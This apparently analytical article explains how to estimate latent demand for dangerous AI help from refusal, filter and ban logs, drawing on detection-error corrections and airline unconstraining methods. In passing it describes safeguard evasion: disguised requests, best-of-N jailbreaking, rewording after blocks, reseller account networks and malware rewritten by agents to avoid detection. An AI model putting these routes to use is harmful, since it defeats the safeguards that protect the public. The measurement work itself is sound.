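# Estimating Demand for Dangerous AI Capabilities from Usage Logs Shaped by Refusals

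## What refusal logs record and what they leave out

Companies that run large AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for making a pathogen more infectious or for breaking into a power company's network. Their safeguards include training the model to decline, running separate filters that block dangerous text, limiting who can use the strongest models, and closing the accounts of people who keep trying to get this help. A refusal is a response that withholds the requested help, whether the model writes it or a filter imposes it.

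AI companies also count what they stop, and some publish the totals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. At best, such a figure reflects attempts, meaning requests for prohibited help that reach the system, rather than the number of people who want dangerous help. People make these attempts knowing or suspecting that safeguards are in place. Anyone deciding whether to relax a safeguard, or judging a company's claim that one works, needs to know the latent demand, which is the requests people would make, or the number of people who would make them, under a stated level of access without that safeguard.

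The definition of latent demand has to specify the level of access. Suppose 100 people would ask a free chatbot for a toxin recipe if it answered such questions, and 40 of them would still ask if they had to pay and show identification. Latent demand is then 100 under free access and 40 under paid, verified access.

Now suppose a provider refused 10,000 requests for help with pathogens in March and 5,000 in April. Perhaps fewer people wanted the help. Perhaps just as many wanted it, but some had given up after earlier refusals (deterrence) or had taken the question to another model, tool or source (displacement). Some may have learned to send disguised requests, worded so that the system does not recognise their purpose. Or the detector may simply have got worse after an update. A simple equation shows why the count cannot settle the matter:

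*R* = *D* × *a* × *r* + *F*

Here *R* is the number of refusals, *D* is latent demand, *a* is the share of that demand that reaches this provider as attempts, *r* is the share of attempts that the safeguards recognise and refuse, and *F* is the number of harmless requests refused by mistake. The provider observes *R* and has to estimate the rest. The table uses invented numbers, with *F* set to zero, to show how three quite different sets of conditions in April could produce the same halving.

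| Month and explanation | Latent demand | Attempts at this provider | Share recognised | Refused | Unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 12,500 | 12,500 | 80% | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| April: less interest | 6,250 | 6,250 | 80% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| April: deterrence or displacement | 12,500 | 6,250 | 80% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| April: disguise or a weaker detector | 12,500 | 12,500 | 40% | 5,000 | 7,500 |

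In the last row, three times as many dangerous requests get through as in March, even though the headline figure has halved. In the row above it, 6,250 requests have disappeared, and it matters a lot whether the people behind them gave up or switched to a model with no safeguards.

Real counts change for such reasons, and *F* alone can change them by more than half. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained filter then cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing, mainly by letting through everyday health and study questions. Five weeks earlier, the company had changed its cybersecurity filter, and it acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new version flags harmless requests more often during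 routine coding. Before that, Anthropic had suspended the model for all users from 12 June to 1 July because of US export controls, so there were no refusals to count for almost three weeks, regardless of demand.

The share recognised, *r*, also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, the new model refused 82.9% of the requests marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. If users had sent both models these test requests, the refusal count would have risen by a quarter or more with no change in demand.

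Changes in users' permissions have a similar effect. OpenAI gives vetted security teams a looser setting, under which Astra completes 92% of test tasks that call for a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 2.4% under the standard setting. In a month when many teams passed the vetting, refusals would drop even if every team kept making the same requests.

### One request, from account to ban

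When a user asks a chatbot how to raise the yield of a toxin, the provider starts with an account and whatever details the user gave on signing up, but one operator can control many accounts and many people can share one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who use fraudulent accounts to give access to banned users and barred countries. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts, and a new account replaces each one that Anthropic closes. When a business builds an app on the model, thousands of users may share a single customer account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user, but only some of the traffic will carry one.

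The message then goes to a blocking classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and stops those it judges dangerous. In Astra's case, a fast first classifier decides only whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model determines where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This step can leave a score and a category in the record, which may not describe what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a document the user merely opened can set off a block.

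If the message gets through, the model itself may decline. The log records this refusal as ordinary text, so somebody has to classify the replies to count refusals. Astra also applies a stricter boundary to accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk, and refuses them a wider range of cybersecurity questions. A user with a bad history therefore gets more refusals than a new user who sends identical words.

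For higher-risk uses of Astra, a classifier also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If harmful content seems to be coming, the classifier pauses the text until a second check confirms the block or releases the text. The log of a blocked reply may therefore contain a partial answer that the user may have already read. Blocks can also be easy to overlook. When a program calls Fable directly and the developer hasn't set up an alternative model, a blocked request returns the code for a successful call with a note of why it stopped, so an analyst who counted only failed calls would miss it.

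One person with one question may leave two or three blocks in the logs and, after some rewording, an answer. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request runs again by default on a less capable model. If the user switches back to Fable, the same block can recur because the original question is still in the conversation. Anthropic says that editing the message before retrying often helps. The extreme case is best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works.

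How long this data is stored depends on the product and on whether a filter flagged the conversation. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of two years for conversations flagged as violations and seven years for the classifier's scores. A conversation the user deletes is removed from storage within 30 days unless it was flagged or the law requires otherwise. The material kept longest is therefore what the detector already caught. If a user deletes a disguised, unflagged request, it is soon gone and a better detector can't find it later. Once the flagged text is gone too, researchers can't check the remaining scores against it.

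AI companies can have even fewer records of business customers' use. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps no prompts or responses after processing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the customer can hold the logs in its own cloud account and receives the warnings itself.

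Review happens after the event and covers few accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply a stricter setting, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Reviewers produce the most detailed records, which include some description of purpose and method, but the published ones are a poor sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases "aren't typical misuse"; the company chose them as the most notable and novel.

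A ban ends the record for that account, and it is hard to infer much from the published totals. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the next six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). Any of the explanations in the table would fit this 37% fall. The count then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the following half-year. The totals have no breakdown by type of harm, and they can include people who broke the terms of service or signed up from an unsupported country. The 2025 editions mention only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, so part of the later rise may come from a wider definition.

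### Censoring, truncation and the airline parallel

Usage logs can be incomplete in two ways, which statisticians call censoring and truncation. Censoring means that observation stopped at some value, so the analyst knows only that the true quantity is at least that large. If a provider bans an account after its fourth prohibited request, the provider knows only that the user would have sent at least four. Truncation means that some cases are not recorded at all. For example, someone who reads on a forum that the chatbot refuses such questions may never open an account, and so never appears in the logs. An analyst can tell which records are censored, but not how many cases are missing because of truncation.

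Airlines have long faced a similar problem. If an airline offers 40 cheap seats on a flight and sells all 40, it knows only that at least 40 people wanted one. If it sells 25, the limit had no effect, and sales equal demand at that price. An airline that forecasts next year's demand from last year's sales will therefore underestimate demand for the most popular flights. *Evaluation of Unconstraining Methods in Airlines’ Revenue Management Systems* (2020) attributes this error to booking limits and to airlines not recording the requests they reject. It compares eight methods of unconstraining, which means estimating what demand would have been without the limit.

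A ban or a cap on messages resembles an airline's booking limit, and the same family of methods may help with it. Unlike the airline, which has no record of the requests it rejects, an AI provider usually logs a refused prompt with its time, account and wording. A provider that keeps no data for some customers is closer to the airline's position. Even with full logs, a provider misses later attempts that the refusal or ban prevented, disguised attempts, and people who never use the service.

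Bans also differ from booking limits in whom they cut off. A booking limit turns away whoever arrives after the last cheap seat is sold, whereas bans fall on the users who tried hardest, a pattern statisticians call informative censoring. An analyst who projects from the milder users who remain will underestimate what the banned users would have done.

People seeking a weapon also have more reason than travellers to hide what they want. Anthropic reports that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Their requests may well be in the log but labelled harmless, which is a detector error rather than missing data. In *The PPOu Framework*, a scheme for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out that much misuse will probably go undetected and that the analysis will be biased if the undetected cases differ systematically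 from the detected ones. Here they very likely do differ, since people who are better at disguising their requests are less likely to be detected. Multiplying the detected cases by some factor might therefore give the right number of attempts but misrepresent who makes them.

### Four losses

Correcting the labels yields, at best, the true number of attempts. Four things are still missing between that number and latent demand.

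The first omission is the repeat attempts that a ban or usage limit prevents. These are censored in the usual statistical sense, because the provider knows which accounts it stopped, when, and how many requests each had made by then.

Refusals also end conversations early, which hides how serious users are more than how many there are. A student and a would-be poisoner may open with the same question about a toxin. If the model answers, the student is satisfied and the poisoner goes on to ask about quantities and delivery. If it refuses, the log contains only two identical questions, with nothing to distinguish the users. This matters because, in OpenAI's view, someone pursuing a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so a single opening question is weak evidence of danger.

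Unlike a ban, a user's decision to leave has no recorded date or stated reason. The inactive account looks the same whether the person lost interest, opened a new account under another name, or downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run on their own hardware outside the developer's control.

Finally, the log omits people who never send a request because they expect a refusal, fear being reported, or already have a source they prefer. This loss is called truncation, and analysts cannot correct for it using one provider's log alone. They need outside evidence, such as surveys or the records of other services.

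Published work supplies parts of a method for these problems. Airline researchers have tested ways to fill in cut-off booking data, and others have studied chatbot logs or periods when a safeguard was missing. No published study appears to have used a refusal log to estimate latent demand for a deployed model, so for now anyone who wants such a figure has to combine work done for other purposes.

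## Choosing what to count and correcting for detection errors

An estimate of latent demand needs to specify a unit, a harm, a period and a level of access. One definition that includes all four is "the number of people who would ask a free chatbot for step-by-step help producing a toxin between July and September 2026, if it answered." The phrase "demand for help with biological weapons" specifies only the harm, and only loosely. Two analysts who use the fuller definition may still reach different numbers, but they will be estimating the same thing.

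### From requests to people

Requests are the easiest unit to count, but they are a poor measure of how many people want dangerous help. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 requests about toxins in a month, and two research groups testing the safeguards sent 4,000 of them. The other 6,000 come from only 2,000 conversations, because users reworded their questions and tried again. Those conversations belong to 1,000 accounts, which 800 people control. If 600 of these people asked out of curiosity and never returned, 200 people remain, or one for every 50 flagged requests.

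The numbers are invented, but testers can produce refusals on that scale. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to each of six commercial models. Only 601 of the prompts came from collections of harmful requests, yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced 1,584 refusals, including those imposed by a filter. Jordan then sent every refused prompt from outside the harmful collections four more times, which added 18,072 conversations across the six models. AI companies also pay for such testing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a filtered Claude model for rewards of up to $15,000, and estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. A provider can exclude the accounts it set up for its own testers, but an independent researcher's account may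 look like any other customer's.

Curious users are harder to remove from the count. Someone who asks one question about a toxin and leaves may have been merely curious, or may have wanted the answer badly and given up after the refusal. An analyst who drops everyone with a single request therefore excludes some of the deterred users the estimate is supposed to include. Reporting both figures from the example, 800 and 200, and explaining the difference is safer.

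Software adds requests too. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage operator whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect his group's malware and, if so, rewrote it and tested it again. The number of requests in such a case depends mostly on how many rounds of rewriting it took, so it is a poor measure of how many people wanted malware.

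A refused user may also get an answer by resending the same prompt. When Jordan resent prompts that a model had refused once, Opus 5 gave a mix of refusals and answers for about 10% of them. The figure for the other five models ranged from 2% to 15%, though Jordan warns that these shares are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Counting conversations removes most of this repetition, but a conversation has no natural length. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post by a co-author of OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, notes that many people keep a single endless conversation that jumps between topics. One flagged conversation might then hold a year of unrelated questions. A task may also be spread over so many conversations that none looks wrong. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam in which no single conversation broke its rules. It noticed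 them only with Clio, a tool that looks for patterns across conversations. A workable compromise is to group one account's requests on the same subject within, say, a week, and count each group as one episode.

Accounts are the natural unit for bans, but an account used in an attack can belong to a victim. Anthropic's threat report also describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The log would have attributed those attempts to the company, which knew nothing about them. Resellers run thousands of accounts on behalf of many customers, so it is unclear whether counting accounts makes the estimate too high or too low.

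Counting people requires data from outside the log. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a panel of people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations over the twelve months to June 2026, or about 52 conversations each. These figures help estimate how many ordinary users produced a given number of conversations. The panel is a poor basis for counting would-be poisoners, because they are unlikely to agree to share their chats with a university.

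The choice of period matters more when counting people than when counting requests, because monthly request counts can be added to get an annual count, but adding monthly counts of people can count the same person more than once. If 100 people ask each month, the annual count could be anywhere from 100, if they are the same people every month, to 1,200, if they are all new. An analyst should also avoid periods in which the provider changed its filters, or split them at the change.

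### Danger, intent and access

Defining dangerous requests by topic would also include many harmless ones. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases the model then complied every time. The refusals evidently depended on what the user would have received, at least for these prompts, which came from outside the harmful collections. It therefore makes sense for an estimate of demand for dangerous capabilities to count only requests for help that someone could act on.

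Intent is still uncertain, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. Anthropic's threat report covers biological misuse, but the company chose its cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often a worrying question about a pathogen comes from a legitimate laboratory. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends using illustrative examples for communication and basing conclusions on statistics for the whole population.

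Anthropic's researchers faced the same ambiguity when they scored accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) add three signals: the threat the user seems to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They don't multiply the signals because a novice experimenting with a coding tool might accidentally produce a working, self-spreading exploit. The novice's intent would be zero, so multiplication would put the risk at zero despite the exploit.

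Adding the scores makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate. It is less suitable for estimating demand, because a middling total can mean obvious malice with little help from the model, or a lot of help with no malice. Demand estimates work better with two separate labels, one for what the user asked for and one for why. The first is usually easier to assign and is enough for estimating latent demand as defined here. The second is necessary for any claim about how many people intend harm.

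When reviewers can't determine intent, they can still report a range. Suppose they read 1,000 flagged conversations about biology and judge 20 clearly malicious, 900 clearly legitimate and 80 unclear. The malicious share is between 2% and 10%. A provider that published only one of these figures would be treating the 80 unclear conversations as either all legitimate or all malicious. Account history may narrow the range. Inviting users to apply for vetted access may also help, though legitimate users may ignore the invitation.

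Counts from one model may also not carry over to another with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in its threat report involved Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. Fable was on sale for less than three months of that time and had tighter filters than the older models. Attackers may have avoided Fable because of its filters, had too little time to start misusing it, or successfully disguised their requests. The lack of other cases is therefore weak evidence about how many people would misuse Fable if the filters were off.

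### Bans, appeals and selected cases

Published counts rarely include such definitions. Anthropic's count of 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, for example, combines bans for dangerous requests with bans for other violations, such as use from an unsupported region.

Anthropic also reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans over the same six months. These figures are not enough to work out how many bans were mistakes, because the people who appealed may not be typical of everyone banned. Overturned bans were 0.37% of all bans and 10.6% of appeals. If those who appealed were typical, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong.

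The users who appealed are probably not typical. Someone banned by mistake has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with many other accounts, so 10.6% is likely too high. But 0.37% is likely too low, because it counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct, and many people banned by mistake will have gone elsewhere instead of appealing. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from before January, and a reviewer can uphold a mistaken ban. The two percentages differ by a factor of nearly 30, and the appeal figures alone cannot narrow that gap. They also don't cover the dangerous accounts that the company failed to ban.

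More detailed reporting is possible. Anthropic separates its reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house by how it found the material. Of 15,079 reports in the half-year, 12,614 came from matching files against a database of known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. About 84% of the reports came from file matching, which works only on material somebody has already identified. With a similar breakdown of bans, by harm and by detection method, readers could tell whether a rise came from users or from a new detector.

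The study by Guru and colleagues is much more specific about harm. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and identifies 13,873 actions by their users, from writing malware to stealing passwords. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so these counts are not totals. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so the 832 are well under a tenth of a percent of its bans over the study period. The selection probably also favours accounts that operated for some time before the ban, because an account closed after one request would have left little to classify.

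The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as a change in attackers' behaviour, but they concede that better detection may have contributed. Even if attackers behaved no differently, the whole increase could be explained by the company becoming about two and a half times as good at finding higher-risk accounts and no better at finding low-risk ones. For example, if it caught 100 higher-risk and 200 low-risk accounts in the first half, then 255 and 200 in the second, the share would rise to 56%. The researchers also report that attackers increasingly asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered. This fits their interpretation, but the evidence comes from the same detectors, which the company has been adjusting to look for high-risk behaviour.

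Studies of general AI use don't necessarily avoid the selection in usage logs, because several of them remove the relevant conversations before counting. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's study excluded banned and deleted accounts and all business traffic. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws its sample from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, after discarding chats that met with an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial. These exclusions are reasonable in research on everyday use, but they remove dangerous requests, so a rate of such requests calculated from the remaining data would be close to zero.

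Independent data can avoid a company's filters, though so far only on a small scale. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations that 5,000 users agreed to share in seven earlier research projects. Anka Reuel of Stanford, one of its leaders, complains that no independent source can corroborate what the companies publish. If one conversation in 1,600 were dangerous, the Observatory would have about 15, too few to learn much about any particular harm, and people who want a weapon are presumably less willing than most to share their chats. Anthropic has also let outside researchers query its own conversation data through a tool called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic says it checked their proposals for legal risk but did not steer them towards flattering results.

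Public collections may still be unrepresentative when combined. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could often identify which of two collections a conversation came from. It was right at least 95% of the time when one collection contained prompts by paid workers, and 63% of the time when both were versions of WildChat, where guessing would give 50%. A rate of dangerous requests measured in one collection may therefore be badly wrong for another, and for a provider's own traffic.

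### Counting every refusal

Even with the full log, a provider can undercount refusals if it counts only filter stops or only the model's written refusals. In Jordan's tests, a filter stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts before or while Opus 5 was answering, and the model itself declined another 790. Counting only the written refusals would have missed half the total. Filters stopped 146 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and 38 and 19 for two Google models, while the input filters for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini stopped none. Models therefore can't be compared by filter stops alone.

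Written refusals are also easy to misread. A common shortcut is to search for replies that open with a stock apology. On the full set of prompts, Jordan found that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two AI judges that read the replies put it at 20.9%. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. The method undercounted refusals by Opus 5, giving 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model tends to decline in a conversational tone. GPT-5 mini therefore appeared to refuse nearly five times as often as Opus 5 under phrase matching, but less than twice as often under the judges' ratings.

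### Correcting the flagged share

Even a complete count of flags contains false alarms and omits dangerous requests that the detector missed. Two rates describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous conversations that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. Every flag is either a correct detection or a false alarm, so

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

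Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The numerator removes false alarms from the flagged share, and the denominator scales up the result to account for missed cases. The formula works only if the detector is better than chance, which means its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

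Suppose a detector flags 0.10% of conversations, or 1,000 in a million, and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. If its specificity is 99.95%, the true share is 0.0005 / 0.7995, or about 0.0625%. That means 625 dangerous conversations per million, of which the detector caught 500 and missed 125. The other 500 flags were false alarms. The table shows how the estimate changes if the specificity is slightly different.

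| Specificity | False alarms per million harmless conversations | Estimated true share | Dangerous conversations per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.125% | 1,250 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.1125% | 1,125 |
| 99.95% | 500 | 0.0625% | 625 |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

Lowering the specificity from 99.95% to 99.90% reduces the estimate to zero. Below 99.90%, the formula returns a negative number, which means one of the inputs is wrong, because a detector that inaccurate would have flagged more than 0.10% of conversations. Errors in sensitivity matter less. If the detector caught 40% of dangerous conversations instead of 80%, the estimate would double to 0.125%.

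Real filters may well fall short of the specificity this requires. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested a filter for chemical weapons on ordinary Claude traffic and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. If nearly all the extra refusals fell on harmless requests, which seems likely, specificity was about 99.6%. At the true share in the example, such a filter would raise seven or eight false alarms for each dangerous conversation it caught. That is tolerable in a safeguard, since it annoys only a few users, but it makes the raw count almost useless as a measure of demand.

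Sensitivity is also uncertain, because real attackers can keep looking for wording that gets through. The same filtered system refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts its developers had held back for testing, compared with 14% without the filter. A provider should treat such a test result as a probable upper limit on sensitivity. Calculating the estimate at several lower values would also help.

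### Errors by person and by subject

These rates apply only to the unit for which they were measured. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 99.95% per conversation, and a harmless user has 52 conversations in a year, the average in the Rutgers panel. If errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags the user at least once is 1 − 0.9995^52, or about 2.6%. Among a million harmless users, it would wrongly flag about 26,000. Counting only users with two or more flags would reduce that number to about 330. But errors are not independent. A toxicologist will trigger the same false alarm week after week, so the stricter rule will exclude users flagged once by chance but still count the toxicologist.

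Sensitivity also depends on how many times a person tries. If four independent attempts each had an 80% chance of being detected, the chance of catching the person at least once would be 99.8%. In practice, a disguise that works once will often work again, so the true figure for a skilled user may be far lower.

False alarms also vary with the kind of question. Jordan used eight sets of prompts that outside researchers had labelled harmless. The filter on Opus 5 stopped none of the 300 prompts in one set and 17.4% of the 1,319 in another. All eight sets are designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the higher rate is weak evidence about everyday traffic. But the variation between sets means that a single specificity for all traffic is an average that shifts with the mix of subjects.

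A constructed example shows how much this can distort an estimate. Suppose 1% of conversations concern biology and have a false-alarm rate of 4%, while the rate for everything else is 0.01%. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.05%, as in the worked example. When the academic year begins, the share of biology doubles to 2%, which raises the overall false-alarm rate to 0.09% and the flagged share from 0.10% to 0.14%. An analyst who kept using the old specificity would conclude that the share of dangerous requests had almost doubled, from 0.0625% to 0.11%, when the only change was that students had returned. Rutgers University found a similar seasonal pattern, with questions about schoolwork rising in late August and falling by half over the winter break. Applying the correction separately to each subject and then adding up the results avoids this error.

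### Reviewing what the detector passed

The surest way to learn the detector's error rates is to have people read a random sample of conversations, including some it did not flag. Reading only flagged conversations shows how many flags are false alarms, but not how many cases the detector missed. A simple random sample of all conversations would be inefficient, because at 625 relevant conversations per million, a reviewer would have to read about 1,600 to find one.

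Stratified review partly avoids this problem. The analyst divides the traffic into groups by the detector's score, draws a random sample within each group, and multiplies the share of dangerous conversations in each sample by the size of its group. The table applies this method to the same million imaginary conversations.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Found dangerous | Estimated dangerous |
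|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged, high score | 9,000 | 900 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged, low score | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 600, close to the true 625. The analyst doesn't need to know sensitivity or specificity beforehand and can calculate both from the results. The low-scoring conversations could still contain cases, even though the bottom row shows zero. When reviewers find none in a sample of *n*, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 5,000 conversations that is 0.06%, or nearly 600 of the 990,000, about as many as the estimate already counts. To lower that limit to 100, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 low-scoring conversations and find none.

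Few companies would pay people to read so much, so an AI model will probably do the first reading, and its labels will then need checking. To check two AI judges that labelled whether a model had refused, Jordan compared their labels with those of one human, who labelled 100 replies without seeing the judges' answers. The judges agreed with each other on 89 replies, and the human agreed with them on 81 of those, or 91%. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the human labelled it an answer. Jordan deliberately drew most of the sample from the kinds of reply where mistakes were likely, and so considers 91% a cautious figure. A provider can sample its replies the same way, but it needs to weight each kind of reply by its real share of traffic before applying the error rate to all its traffic.

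Using labelled conversations from elsewhere would save effort, but differences between collections make this harder. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* suggests a partial fix. The method trains a classifier to recognise conversations from a target collection, then favours outside conversations in proportion to the odds that they belong to the target. Models trained on this selection were better at predicting what users in the target collection would write than models trained on a random selection of the same size. A provider might weight public conversations in the same way when measuring a detector's false alarms, although the study did not test a detector. The method cannot help with kinds of request that the public data lacks, which probably include requests for serious weapons help.

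Human reviewers also miss some disguised requests. Pathogen work presented as a vaccine project convincingly enough to fool the filter may well fool a reviewer who reads the same text. A reviewer who reads conversations one at a time would also miss a task split across twenty harmless-looking ones. A provider can measure how often reviewers miss disguised requests by planting some among the conversations under review and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without this check, the corrected figure covers only attempts that a careful reader could recognise.

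## Estimating repeat attempts cut off by bans and limits

After correcting for detection errors, a provider still has to estimate how many more requests each banned user would have sent. Researchers have worked on the airline version of this problem since the mid-1990s, and some of their methods transfer to banned accounts. But the estimate can depend almost entirely on an assumption about behaviour after the ban, for which there is no data.

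### How airlines fill in capped bookings

To forecast demand for a Friday flight, an airline looks at similar past Fridays, including some when the cheap seats sold out. The figures below come from an example in *A Comparison of Unconstraining Methods to Improve Revenue Management Systems*, a working paper by Crystal, Ferguson and colleagues that appeared in a journal in 2007 with Carrie Queenan as first author.

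| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Flight 4 | Flight 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True demand | 100 | 110 | 91 | 95 | 103 | 99.8 |
| Booking limit | 98 | 105 | 103 | 99 | 102 | |
| Recorded | 98 (capped) | 105 (capped) | 91 | 95 | 102 (capped) | 98.2 |

The airline sees only the bottom two rows. If it discards the capped flights, it gets a mean of 93, which is far too low because popular flights are the ones that sell out. Treating the recorded numbers as actual demand gives a mean of 98.2.

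Averaging, a slightly more careful method, replaces each capped figure with the mean of the uncapped flights, unless the capped figure is already higher. Ferguson and Queenan (2009), in *Starting with Good Inputs*, describe it as commonly used and teach it to business students. It changes nothing here because all three capped figures are above the uncapped mean of 93.

Expectation maximisation (EM) also uses the shape of the distribution. The airline version usually assumes that demand follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

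1. Estimate μ and σ from the uncapped flights. In the example they are 93 and 2.
2. Replace each capped figure with the average demand that this curve implies for flights at or above the cap. For a cap *b*, that is μ + σ × φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* = (*b* − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The 98 becomes 98.6, the 105 becomes 105.3 and the 102 becomes 102.4.
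3. Recalculate μ and σ from the completed data, allowing for the uncertainty in the filled-in values. The mean rises to 98.5 and the standard deviation to 5.1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The wider curve produces larger replacements in the next round, which widen the curve further. In this example the mean settles at about 103.5, further from the true 99.8 than the mean of the uncorrected records was. Two uncapped flights are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution, and Crystal and colleagues warn that EM often performs poorly on small samples.

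Projection detruncation, developed at Boeing, repeats the same cycle but replaces the capped figures differently. The analyst chooses a number τ between 0 and 1, then replaces each capped figure with the point that has τ times as much area under the curve to its right as the cap has. If τ is 0.5, that point is the median of the demand above the cap, whereas EM uses the mean, so the first flight's 98 would become 98.5 in the first round instead of 98.6. A lower τ gives higher estimates, so the result depends partly on the analyst's judgement. EM will converge under suitable assumptions, but projection detruncation is not guaranteed to.

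None of these methods takes account of when a flight reached its limit. A flight that sold its last cheap seat a month before departure probably turned away more people than one that sold out the day before. Exponential smoothing, which Crystal and colleagues proposed for this purpose, uses that information. It follows one flight's cumulative bookings day by day and keeps a running estimate of their level and trend:

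forecast for today = level + trend

new level = forecast + α × forecast error

new trend = old trend + β × forecast error

The analyst chooses α and β to make the forecasts fit the days before the cap as closely as possible, then extends the line to departure. The method assumes that bookings would have continued along a straight line, but it needs no assumption about how demand varies between flights and works even if every flight sold out.

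### Why the simulations disagree about EM

Researchers usually test these methods by simulating demand, imposing booking limits on it, and checking how well each method recovers the original figures. In *Better unconstraining of airline demand data in revenue management systems*, Weatherford and Pölt (2002) compared six methods this way: three simple ones (including discarding and averaging), one based on typical booking patterns, EM, and projection detruncation. They found EM and projection detruncation the most robust. When 60–80% of the data was capped, these two methods gave estimates of mean demand 20–80% higher than the simple ones. Using booking data from a major US airline, Weatherford and Pölt also found that better unconstraining could raise revenue by 2–12%.

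Crystal and colleagues simulated three sets of 100 booking curves, each covering 140 days. Demand built up steadily in one set, mostly late in another and mostly early in the third, with an average total of 698 bookings. The table shows each method's error in estimating mean demand, averaged over the three sets. Life tables, which come from medical statistics, estimate the share of cases that continue past each stage.

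| Method | 20% of curves capped | 60% capped | 98% capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.67% | 1.96% | 4.35% |
| Projection detruncation | 0.24% | 1.11% | 3.07% |
| Life tables | 0.17% | 1.19% | 2.81% |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.10% | 0.33% | 1.29% |
| EM | 0.07% | 0.30% | 0.87% |

EM had the lowest average error, although smoothing did better on two of the three sets. Smoothing did worse than EM on the curves with early demand, where it projected the initial rush forward and overestimated the mean by 3.43% at the highest level of capping.

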